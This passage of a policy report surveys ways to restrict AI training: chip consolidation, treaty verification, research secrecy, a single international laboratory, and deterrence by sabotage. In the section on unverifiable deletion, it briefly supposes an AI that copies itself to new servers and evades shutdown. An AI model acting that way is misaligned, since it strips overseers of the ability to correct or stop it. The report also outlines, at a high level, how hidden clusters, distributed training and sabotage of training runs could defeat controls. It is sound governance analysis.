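Companies may also resist. In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks, and only for tampering. Military data centers would be harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors there, but admit that other treaty members might find this unfair. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025), agreements about AI in weapons face even greater resistance, so a treaty has better prospects if it covers only data centers.

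Safeguards inside chips raise the question of who controls the safeguards. In August 2025 China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Whether or not the accusation was true, a treaty that required remote off-switches would create the power China says it fears. By contrast, the IAEA can't shut down a country's reactors remotely. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might make the switches more acceptable, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

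Even a treaty that works may not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. This is a bigger problem for Scher and colleagues, who may need decades, than for Plan A, which assumes the deal will eventually break down and so aims to use the time quickly. Scher and colleagues' draft would also leave the chips intact, so a country that broke the agreement could start a large training run almost at once. They accept this risk to keep today's AI services running.

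### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are discussing AI oversight, but the public initiatives are far from limiting training. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies also signed. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign.

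Any treaty like the ones above needs both the United States and China. They have one modest agreement to build on, a 2024 understanding that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons, but their rivalry over chips has intensified since then. The American rule of November 2026 against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect four days before Guterres spoke. The rule might give China a reason to bargain, since a treaty could restore some access, but it also fits China's suspicion that hardware controls are a way to hold it back.

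Scher and colleagues suggest starting with steps that cost little. The two governments could set up a hotline for AI emergencies, tell each other where their large data centers are and give notice of very large training runs. They could also pay for trials of verification equipment, which Harack expects would make a later agreement cheaper and less threatening to national security. If countries agreed on a framework by Guterres's deadline of November 2027, they would at first have to enforce it with inspectors, sales records and network recorders, because few chips would have secure FLOP counters until well into the 2030s.

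## Sequestering chips and knowledge

Governments can sequester an input to AI training, such as chips or knowledge of training methods, with or without a treaty that sets out which states have agreed to a restriction and how they check on one another. They can also agree to a treaty that doesn't require sequestration.

| | Owners keep their chips | A few guarded sites hold the chips |
|---|---|---|
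| One state acts alone | A national registry or licensing law | Keeping chips at home and renting out their use |
| States agree by treaty | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement; Plan A |

Belfield's plan would track and audit chips but leave them on the buyers' premises.

A state acting alone can sequester only the chips it controls. The think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that the United States rent computing power to Chinese customers over the internet instead of selling them chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but a seller can't take back a chip it has sold abroad. Buyers in China can also pass chips on after import or use shell companies to hide their identities, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

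Renting gives a government this control only if it supervises the rentals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that American officials could attach conditions to American chips in foreign data centers but hadn't, and that they had few legal tools for chips inside the United States. The November 2026 rule has since dealt with the foreign data centers.

### Calling in the chips

Scher and colleagues' draft would call in every cluster above its limit of 16 H100s. Owners could not split up a cluster or move chips between sites to stay below the limit. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, because someone might repair it and use it in secret. Smaller holdings could stay where they were, but governments would have to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales so that nobody could build a cluster from loose chips.

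Officials would start the search by comparing owners' reports with sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They could then interview technicians, search suspicious sites and run sting operations against smugglers. On the first day, inspectors would go to the largest data centers to keep anyone from removing chips. They might also visit every aluminum smelter, because a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data center and could hide one.

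Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay open with added cameras and seals. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to a larger monitored site, and their owners would use them remotely. Inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours, and a country with too many sites to monitor would have to merge some.

Private owners could keep legal title to their chips. Governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity at monitored sites. If the US government seized the chips, the Constitution would require it to pay for them. A million H100s at $26,000 each would cost $26 billion.

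Owners could run existing models and ordinary non-AI software at the monitored sites. Connecting the chips with slow cables is a simple safeguard against training, because training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does. Compression methods like the one behind Covenant-72B weaken this safeguard, although a model too large for one server still needs fast links between servers.

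Scher and colleagues consider consolidation the only feasible option for today's chips, short of destroying them all. Current chips can't reliably report their location or activity, and owners can refuse to install tracking software, so inspectors need physical access. Secure monitoring inside the chip might take two to five years to develop, then another four years to include in new chips or one to two years to retrofit to old ones. Governments would still have to find the old chips to retrofit them.

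### Ten owners or a hundred thousand

The cost of calling in chips depends on the number of owners as well as the number of chips. If h is the number of owners, n the number of chips, a the cost of dealing with one owner and b the cost of handling one chip, the total is

a × h + b × n

Suppose a government collects a million H100s, from ten owners in one case and a hundred thousand in the other. The table uses assumed staff time of 1,000 working days for each large owner and five for each small one.

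| | Ten owners | 100,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per owner | 100,000 | 10 |
| Power use per owner | 125 megawatts | 12.5 kilowatts |
| Staff time | 10,000 days (45 person-years) | 500,000 days (2,300 person-years) |
| New monitored space | Little or none | Up to 1.25 gigawatts |
| Chips missed, on average, if each owner has a 1% chance of hiding them | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Dealing with a small owner takes a two-hundredth as much work as dealing with a large one, but there are so many more small owners that the total work is 50 times as much. Their chips also have to be moved, and someone has to build or clear space for them.

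The average number of missing chips is the same in both cases, but the chips are much harder to find in the second. With ten owners, there is a 90% chance that nobody hides anything. If one owner does hide chips, 100,000 are missing from a site that satellites can probably see. With a hundred thousand owners, about 1,000 of them hide ten chips each, and police have to search offices and homes. Sales records would also lead police to innocent people who had already sold or scrapped their chips.

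The draft avoids the second case by exempting anyone with ten chips. That is reasonable as long as ten H100s need about eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed a hundredfold, ten chips could get the same result in a month, and the limit would have to fall far enough to cover all hundred thousand owners.

Scher and colleagues expect the real distribution to look more like the first case, with most chips in a few large clusters that inspectors can secure within days. They base this on data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The data also excludes any system that started up with less than 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. It therefore provides useful evidence about large sites but little about clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

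### Limiting sales and renting access

A milder policy would let existing owners keep their chips, limit how many chips small buyers could purchase, and offer those buyers remote access to chips instead. Many of them would hardly notice, since even leading AI companies rent most of their hardware. Remote access can also attract countries to a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests letting member states use the coalition's clusters for beneficial work and helping poorer members with the costs of joining.

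People who rent have less independence than owners, because a government could pressure the cloud company to watch them or cut them off.

Plan A has a separate proposal for consumer hardware. According to a defense of the plan, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If production were on course to double, as it would by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments could cap sales with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI. But the 5% to 10% estimate applies only to matching the frontier, not to reaching a fixed level of danger.

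### Switching chips off or destroying them

The draft requires chips to be switched off when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, but this is easy to reverse. Destroying them would give other countries more time to respond if one abandoned the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled both the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer monitoring because they think members could detect and stop a violation in time.

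*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to limit the number of chips as well as guard them. In its model, two rival countries pause frontier AI and watch each other for secret advances. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can catch up with the paused frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to react. In one example, the countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the shrinking reaction time is a problem for any treaty that lets chip production continue.

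In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one participant proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting research on algorithms continue, and thought this could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. But if training efficiency still tripled every year, it would improve 14-million-fold in 15 years. The proposal therefore depends on a chip shortage drastically slowing that research, which Barnett's study of past discoveries suggests is unlikely.

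Destroying chips also doesn't make hidden ones easier to find. Officials can destroy only the chips they locate, and owners have more reason to hide chips that would be destroyed than chips they could keep using.

### Restricting research that lowers hardware needs

Guarding large clusters does little good if someone discovers how to train a dangerous model on ten chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and new ways to manufacture them. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

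Companies couldn't avoid a ban by dividing the work among countries. If a firm in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop it. MIRI also thinks researchers who move to a non-member state to continue banned work should risk arrest, and it wants members to fund safer jobs for former AI developers. An international center founded in 1994 did something similar for Soviet nuclear scientists to keep them from selling their skills to countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

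American law treats some knowledge as secret from the moment someone discovers it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about making nuclear weapons unless officials clear it for publication, even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

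The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers a wider range of technology. If officials think that revealing an invention would harm national security, they can issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government involvement, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2016). However, 39 of the 132 new orders in fiscal year 2017 covered private inventions in which the government had no property interest (FAS, 2017). By September 2018, 5,792 orders were in effect, and FAS noted that the government had not released its current criteria.

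These laws show that a democracy can restrict technical knowledge for decades, but they would be harder to apply to AI. The patent office learns of an invention because the inventor applies for a patent, whereas an AI researcher can put a new method online the day they devise it. Anyone who already had enough chips could also use a leaked training method, while a leaked bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium.

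### What secrecy could still protect

Governments can't make published methods secret again. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how compute, data and design affect a model's abilities. Leading companies now keep more of their methods to themselves. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thinks that a group relying on public methods might be several months behind them. Research restrictions could therefore keep the hardware requirement close to its present level, but they couldn't raise it.

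Even that would help a treaty, and it is more plausible because few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the compute to develop a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and someone who has never worked at a leading company might invent a very different kind of algorithm.

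Scher lists 28 ways to enforce research restrictions and considers informants and intelligence work the most useful against secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, software could check code for forbidden research. Governments could also station full-time auditors there, as the United States has done with inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978.

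Small experiments would be hard to catch. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s, and many of the discoveries in Barnett's catalog needed no more than that. But if researchers then tested a new method at a larger scale on a monitored cluster, inspectors could recognize the method in the training code.

Scher informally estimates that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Suppose it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion. If efficiency had been tripling every year, it would take 57 years instead of 5.7 before 16 H100s could match a 10^26 FLOP run with a year of training. If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year, it would take 27 years instead of 2.7. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because the people who continued might include a well-funded government team, and a single breakthrough could bring decades'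 worth of slow progress at once.

### When AI does the research

Restrictions on researchers will matter less once AI can do their work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can replace the experts, after which "only compute is needed", as Scher puts it. The project could then run many copies of an AI researcher, and it would have fewer potential informants because fewer people would be involved.

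Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Data centers could scan prompts and outputs, or run only approved models. But a user could disguise forbidden research as ordinary work, and neither measure would affect a hidden cluster.

Governments could also try to prevent anyone from training a model that can do AI research. Scher's examples include a rule limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. Preventing such models would be hard to enforce, because current tests can't establish the most a model can do. Once a capable model's weights are public, a secret project can run it on any hardware that inspectors have missed. Keeping new methods secret would then depend on finding small clusters, which is also what makes chip consolidation so hard.

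### One closed laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed sequestering chips and knowledge together by having a single international laboratory do all the world's advanced AI development. Member states would ban training above about 10^24 FLOP everywhere else and order cloud companies to block it. The laboratory would begin with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs that people could understand and whose abilities had clear limits. It would build more capable models only after proving that the earlier ones were safe.

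The laboratory's computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would know only their own part of the work and could go to prison for revealing it. They would also have to agree not to work on similar projects after they left. Outside researchers might get remote access to a shared pool of chips, which the proposal calls a "compute bank".

Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project. The US military kept its purpose from the public, even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb's design, so the case is better evidence that a government can hide a project from the public than that it can hide one from a rival state.

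Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of more capable general AI, whereas MAGIC would continue it in a closed laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues recognize the danger that the laboratory might learn how to get the same abilities from smaller models and that, if the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models. A leak would also help groups with little hardware. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the training threshold over time as algorithms improved, but once it was low enough for privately owned clusters to reach, blocking jobs at cloud companies would no longer be enough to enforce it.

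The proposal also acknowledges that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing ones. A network of fewer than ten laboratories would allow more variety but be harder to secure. The proposal does not address whether countries would accept the plan or what laws would enforce it.

### Objections and replies

Guarded sites give a lot of power to whoever controls them. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralized chips and records of what researchers do. They reply that the present course is more dangerous because a private company might build superintelligence first, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This reply is strong if one company is likely to get far ahead, but sequestration may concentrate power more than competition would if many companies are likely to stay close together.

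*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, keep records and accept inspections, and most people's freedom is unaffected. The comparison is convincing when a few large companies own the chips. If a hundred thousand people have them, cocaine may be a better comparison, and the essay blames its ban for no-knock raids and street searches.

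A government could also seize the monitored chips on its territory. Scher and colleagues argue that other members would know where the chips were and could disable them, and that this threat would discourage a seizure. An earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website allowed members to destroy the chips. Either response could lead to war.

Plans to restrict knowledge are especially vulnerable to secret programs. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant wanted American and Chinese officials to work inside each other's AI laboratories while keeping new methods from the public. Another pointed out that if someone discovered an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would have it and either could run it in secret. This arrangement might keep the algorithm away from criminals, but it wouldn't protect the two countries from each other.

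Sequestration would also mean losing some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful advances, even with exceptions for fields such as medicine. Astral Codex Ten raises the concern that other disasters could happen during a long delay, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that better AI might have helped prevent. This is one reason Plan A aims for a delay of years or decades rather than an indefinite halt.

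The last major objection is that secrecy would keep outsiders from checking whether officials were right about the dangers. Plan A therefore guards the chips but requires companies to publish their research. It would also ban new open-weight models after 2030. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a company finds a promising way to make AI learn continuously on the job. Other companies and nonprofits quickly notice, and people debate the risks in public. The discovery would also help any hidden project.

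The AI Futures Project thinks restricting what researchers can say would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though it is open to stricter rules if they have enough political support. Plan A is meant to limit the danger of openness by getting most of its progress from more compute and holding back new algorithms. A hidden project can then read about the latest methods but lacks the chips to make full use of them. If a few servers were enough to train a dangerous model, publishing the method would give such a project almost everything it needed.

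## Which option fits which condition

To choose a restriction, a government has to judge whether a dangerous model already exists and, if none does, estimate how much hardware it takes to train one. The table lists the conditions in the order a government should check them, and the first one that holds determines what can work. The examples assume that someone could train a model in secret for a year before anyone noticed.

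| Condition | Example | What can work |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model exists and copies are circulating | Anyone can download the weights | Defense, and limits on running the model. Training limits come too late for this model |
| Existing chips are not enough to train one | More than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a year's work for Colossus 2, the largest known data center | Limits on making new chips |
| Existing chips are enough, but only in large clusters | 10^26 FLOP, or 8,000 H100s | Treaty limits on clusters |
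| Small groups of AI chips are enough | 10^24 FLOP, or 80 H100s | Moving AI chips to guarded sites and restricting research |
| Ordinary devices are enough | 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or one RTX 5090 gaming card | Control of general-purpose computing, or else secrecy about methods, policing and defense |

Several of these conditions can hold at once for different dangers. GLM 5.3 can already attack outdated browsers, and anyone can download it. Superintelligence might require more computing power than any existing data center can supply. A government worried about both would need better defenses against hackers and limits on new chips.

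### Running a model that already exists

A limit on training can't stop people from using a model whose weights are public, and such models soon need only cheap hardware to run. Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, is that one top gaming card, the RTX 5090, could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card can hold roughly 40 billion parameters if software compresses each one to about half a byte, so Epoch compared the best downloadable models of that size or smaller with the best models of any kind.

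| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on a gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, a ranking by users' preferences | 12.4 months |

The lag in practical use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The calculation also assumed fairly short exchanges. A model that reasons at length needs more working memory, which leaves less room for parameters.

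Open-weight models too large for a gaming card are closer to the frontier. In 2026 they trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, and by six to seven months in hacking ability, according to its *Open-weight models*. Public tests may understate this gap too. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions.

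Britain's AI Security Institute calls the open release of models with dangerous abilities a persistent and irreversible risk. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had measured. If the upper estimate of a 12-month lag between the best models and those that run on a gaming card still holds, and applies to hacking, a gaming card will be able to run an equally capable model by April 2027.

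Being able to run such a model on a gaming card doesn't mean the card could train it. Running a 40-billion-parameter model takes about 22 GB of memory for its compressed parameters, but training it takes about 640 GB. Many small models also get part of their ability from distillation, so their developers would need someone else to train a better large model first.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

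A dangerous model causes problems even if its developer never releases it. Barnett points out that if a company trained one, recognized the danger and deleted it, the company's government would have no way to prove to other governments that every copy was gone. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a memory card and takes little more than two hours to send over a gigabit connection. Training also produces many copies, because the developer spreads the model over many chips and saves it repeatedly.

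Even with tamper-proof records of the training run, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. Barnett therefore wants inspectors to monitor what the developer runs and what data leaves its computers, but acknowledges that a copy of the weights could have left before the monitoring began.

If the weights become public, inspectors have to worry about much smaller clusters. Thirteen H100s can hold a terabyte of weights in memory, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 unmonitored. The treaty could therefore stop people from training a dangerous model but still allow them to run one.

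An AI that could copy itself to new servers and evade shutdown would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, since some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

Training limits can still be worthwhile after a dangerous model spreads, because a later model could be much more dangerous. They are least useful if the model already in circulation can do AI research, because people could use it to reduce the hardware needed to train its successor.

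### Testing the hardware conditions

Limits on production are the easiest hardware controls to enforce. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them. But these limits are sufficient only if nobody can train a dangerous model on existing chips. If training a dangerous model took 10^29 FLOP, about a hundred times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it would take Colossus 2 more than five years.

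Better methods would shorten that time. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after a year and a half of progress, Colossus 2 could get the same result from a one-year run. A company might also shorten the time by linking several data centers. Limits on chip production would therefore soon have to be combined with restrictions on research. The production limits also have to start early, because the stock of chips is growing fast.

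When training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips in one place, treaty limits on clusters can work as long as the main powers accept inspections. To counter distributed training, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. A limit of 640 GB, the memory of eight H100s, would prevent training a model the size of Covenant-72B if each participant had to hold the whole model. Internet providers could also look for the traffic that distributed training creates, although a skilled operator might disguise it.

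Once a small group of chips can train a dangerous model, the number of chips governments have to collect depends on how small that group is. If training takes 10^24 FLOP, owners of eight H100s could keep them, since the training would take ten years. At 10^23 FLOP, those eight chips could finish in a year, and governments would have to collect nearly every AI server. They would have to collect every chip only if the compute needed fell to about 10^22 FLOP, roughly a year's work for one H100. Restrictions on research are meant to keep it from falling that far, so they have to begin while training still takes large clusters.

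If ordinary devices are enough to train dangerous AI, a government would have to regulate gaming computers and perhaps phones, for example with the signed-code rule described earlier. Without such rules, it could try to keep the training method secret, investigate people who seemed to be preparing an attack, and help society adapt. Secrecy would last only until someone leaked the method or discovered it independently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (MIRI, 2025) doubts that defense would be enough, especially against biological weapons.

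### Two inferences that fail

A treaty can still be useful when the world already has enough chips to train a dangerous model, because a secret project can use only the chips it controls and can hide. The existing stock could do about 7,500 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. But if inspectors found every cluster of more than 1,000 H100s, the largest cluster they missed would need eight years for one such run. Whether inspections succeed depends on how the chips they miss compare with the size of the run, as in the capture formula given earlier.

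The mistake probably comes from treating all treaties as limits on production. If existing chips are enough for a dangerous training run, a ban on new ones can't prevent it by itself, but a treaty that also requires finding and monitoring existing chips can.

Some restrictions can work even when chips are cheap. If the price of an H100 fell from $26,000 to $260, the 8,000 chips needed to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year would cost about $2 million, which a small company could afford. They would still fill 1,000 servers and draw about 10 megawatts, so the company would need a large building and a special power connection. Cost would no longer be a barrier, but inspectors could still look for the site.

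This reply has a limit because chips that become cheaper per operation usually also use less power per operation. If power use fell tenfold, the same run would draw one megawatt and be much easier to hide. Cluster limits can therefore still work when chips first become cheap, but they may fail later as chips become more power-efficient.

### How policy changes the conditions

Governments can influence these conditions. A rule against publishing dangerous weights could determine whether training limits still matter. If small buyers rent chips from large data centers instead of owning them, inspectors have fewer places to visit. Keeping efficient training methods secret could slow the fall in the amount of hardware needed.

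Restrictions can also make the situation worse. Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban might stockpile chips beforehand. If export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, inspectors under a later treaty will have more factories to monitor.

The belief that chip controls are futile can be self-fulfilling. Governments that expect chips to spread whatever they do have little reason to track them, and after a few years there may be too many untracked chips to control.

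### *The Closing Window*

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that become dangerous by running longer; training a dangerous model; release or theft of a dangerous model; release of an AI that can survive without human help |
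| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; power spreading among more countries |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

One pathway can lead to another. Barnett counts eight that could directly result in someone training a dangerous model, which might then leak. Growing dependence on AI would make governments more reluctant to give up a useful model and increase public opposition to restraint.

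These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and the categories are broad. Governments can't make people forget a published training method, but they could slow the discovery of the next one. Hidden chips may be almost impossible to find, but they eventually wear out, so governments could regain some control by tracking all the replacements. A publicly released model is the clearest irreversible case, since one surviving copy is enough to make more.

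Barnett argues for acting early mainly because nobody can tell where the point of no return is. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could create a dangerous successor on its own. Governments might not discover that they had waited too long until restraint failed.

Barnett does not recommend an immediate halt. The proposed measures would prepare for one:

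- find existing stocks of AI chips and do more to stop smuggling;
- require new chips to report their location securely in order to work;
- encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips;
- keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections;
- pay for research on monitoring what chips do;
- make developers report their models' abilities, serious incidents and hardware, and protect employees who expose wrongdoing;
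- have the United States and China exchange information about large data centers and AI progress.

Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but gives no figures. They would vary a lot from measure to measure. Checking chips' locations would be cheap, according to the earlier estimate, while steering small buyers away from owning chips would affect many more people.

### An illustrative choice between acting and waiting

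The following example uses invented numbers to show what the decision depends on. A government can adopt Barnett's preparatory measures now, or wait five years until it knows whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to restrain. The table gives the government's guesses about the hardware situation in five years and the chance that restraint would work.

| Condition in five years | Probability | Restraint works if the government acts now | Restraint works if it waits |
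|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model is circulating | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Existing chips are not enough | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Only large clusters are enough | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Small groups of chips are enough | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Ordinary devices are enough | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Restraint has a 49% chance of working if the government acts now and a 27% chance if it waits. Each figure is an average of the chances of success under the different conditions, weighted by how probable each condition is.

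Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI proves dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe unless governments restrain it. The preparatory measures cost 10 units, and the catastrophe costs 1,000 units more than successful restraint would. A government that waits pays the 10 units only if the danger proves real. The expected costs are:

- acting now: 10 + 0.2 × 0.51 × 1,000 = 112
- waiting: 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.73 × 1,000 = 148

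Acting now is better in this example. In general, it is better when

q × L × d > C × (1 − q)

where q is the chance that the danger is real, L the loss from a catastrophe, d the improvement in the chance of successful restraint, and C the cost of the early measures. Here the left side is 44 and the right side is 8.

The result changes if q is below about 4%, if the early measures cost more than 55 units, or if the catastrophe costs less than about 18 times as much as the measures. People who think catastrophe is very unlikely, or who expect early regulation to cost a lot, can therefore reasonably prefer to wait.

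The choice between acting now and waiting depends less on the probabilities of the conditions than one might expect. Suppose the government thinks there is a 45% chance that a dangerous model will be circulating, a 40% chance that ordinary devices will be enough, and a 5% chance of each of the other conditions. Restraint would then probably fail whatever the government did, but the choice would still be almost even. The expected loss would be 190 units from acting now and 189 from waiting.

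The most important assumption is that waiting makes restraint less likely to succeed. If governments could introduce the same measures just as effectively in five years, d would be zero and waiting would be better however large the catastrophe. Barnett gives plausible reasons to think d is well above zero, but nobody has measured it.

The example also assumes that acting early doesn't change the probabilities of the conditions. If early controls kept chips concentrated and moved ten percentage points of probability from "small groups" to "large clusters", the cost of acting now would fall from 112 to 106. If they caused stockpiling and moved ten points the other way, the cost would rise to 118. Acting now would still be better than waiting in both cases, given the other assumptions.

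### The case for waiting

Early controls may prove unnecessary, because developers might learn to make powerful models safe or the feared abilities might never appear. Governments would then have spent money, slowed useful work and gathered information about companies and researchers for nothing. Barnett acknowledges that many of the measures are less useful to governments willing to accept weaker assurance, such as those that rely mainly on holding companies liable for harm.

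Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early, but money spent on controlling it can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better information. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes a choice guided by two thresholds, one environmental and one economic. In related work, Sims notes that the reason to wait is often the stronger of the two in such models, so the best policy can be less protective than the risk of permanent damage alone would suggest. Political inflexibility strengthens the case for waiting, because a policy that is hard to repeal costs more if it was adopted by mistake.

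This argument is stronger against closing chip factories or destroying chips than against keeping a registry, which a government could abandon. Chip rules aren't always hard to repeal, either, as the history of American export controls shows.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) offers an argument for the opposite conclusion. In complex systems, the losses from delay often multiply while the losses from acting early only add up, so waiting for full information can be far more damaging than precaution. Hardware growth partly fits this pattern. At the recent rate, the stock of chips that inspectors would have to account for grows nearly 40-fold in three years. But most new chips go to large data centers that are easy to find, so the effort needed to find the rest may grow more slowly.

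### Deterrence by sabotage

Another reason not to begin with a treaty is that rival states might hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. If one state came close to building an AI that it could use to dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would disable the project, so no state would expect such an attempt to succeed.

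Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on developers and might then secretly corrupt their training runs or make their chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, bomb the site, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect a large project by building it underground. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

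To keep sabotage of AI projects from leading to war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make clear what would provoke each step of escalation, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves ordinary customers. The paper argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. This is a good objection to an unverified pause, but a weaker one to a treaty with inspections, which the paper also supports.

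Deterrence is most plausible when training takes large clusters. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier projects are vulnerable to sabotage because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Ten servers would be harder to find, and therefore harder to sabotage. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, better algorithms, chips and distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary, so deterrence would probably slow AI development but not stop it permanently.

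MAIM would also need some control of hardware from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips, partly because terrorists and rogue states may not respond to threats the way major powers do. The threat of sabotage could replace an agreed limit on large clusters, but it could not replace this tracking.

Critics doubt that the threat would work even against large projects. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay, argues that states lack a clear line that rivals could monitor. Hendrycks suggests acting when a fleet of AIs begins doing AI research without human help, but by then there might be little time left, and ordinary use of AI in research could approach that point gradually. The essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in data centers. Sabotage might also only delay a project, since a developer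 can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

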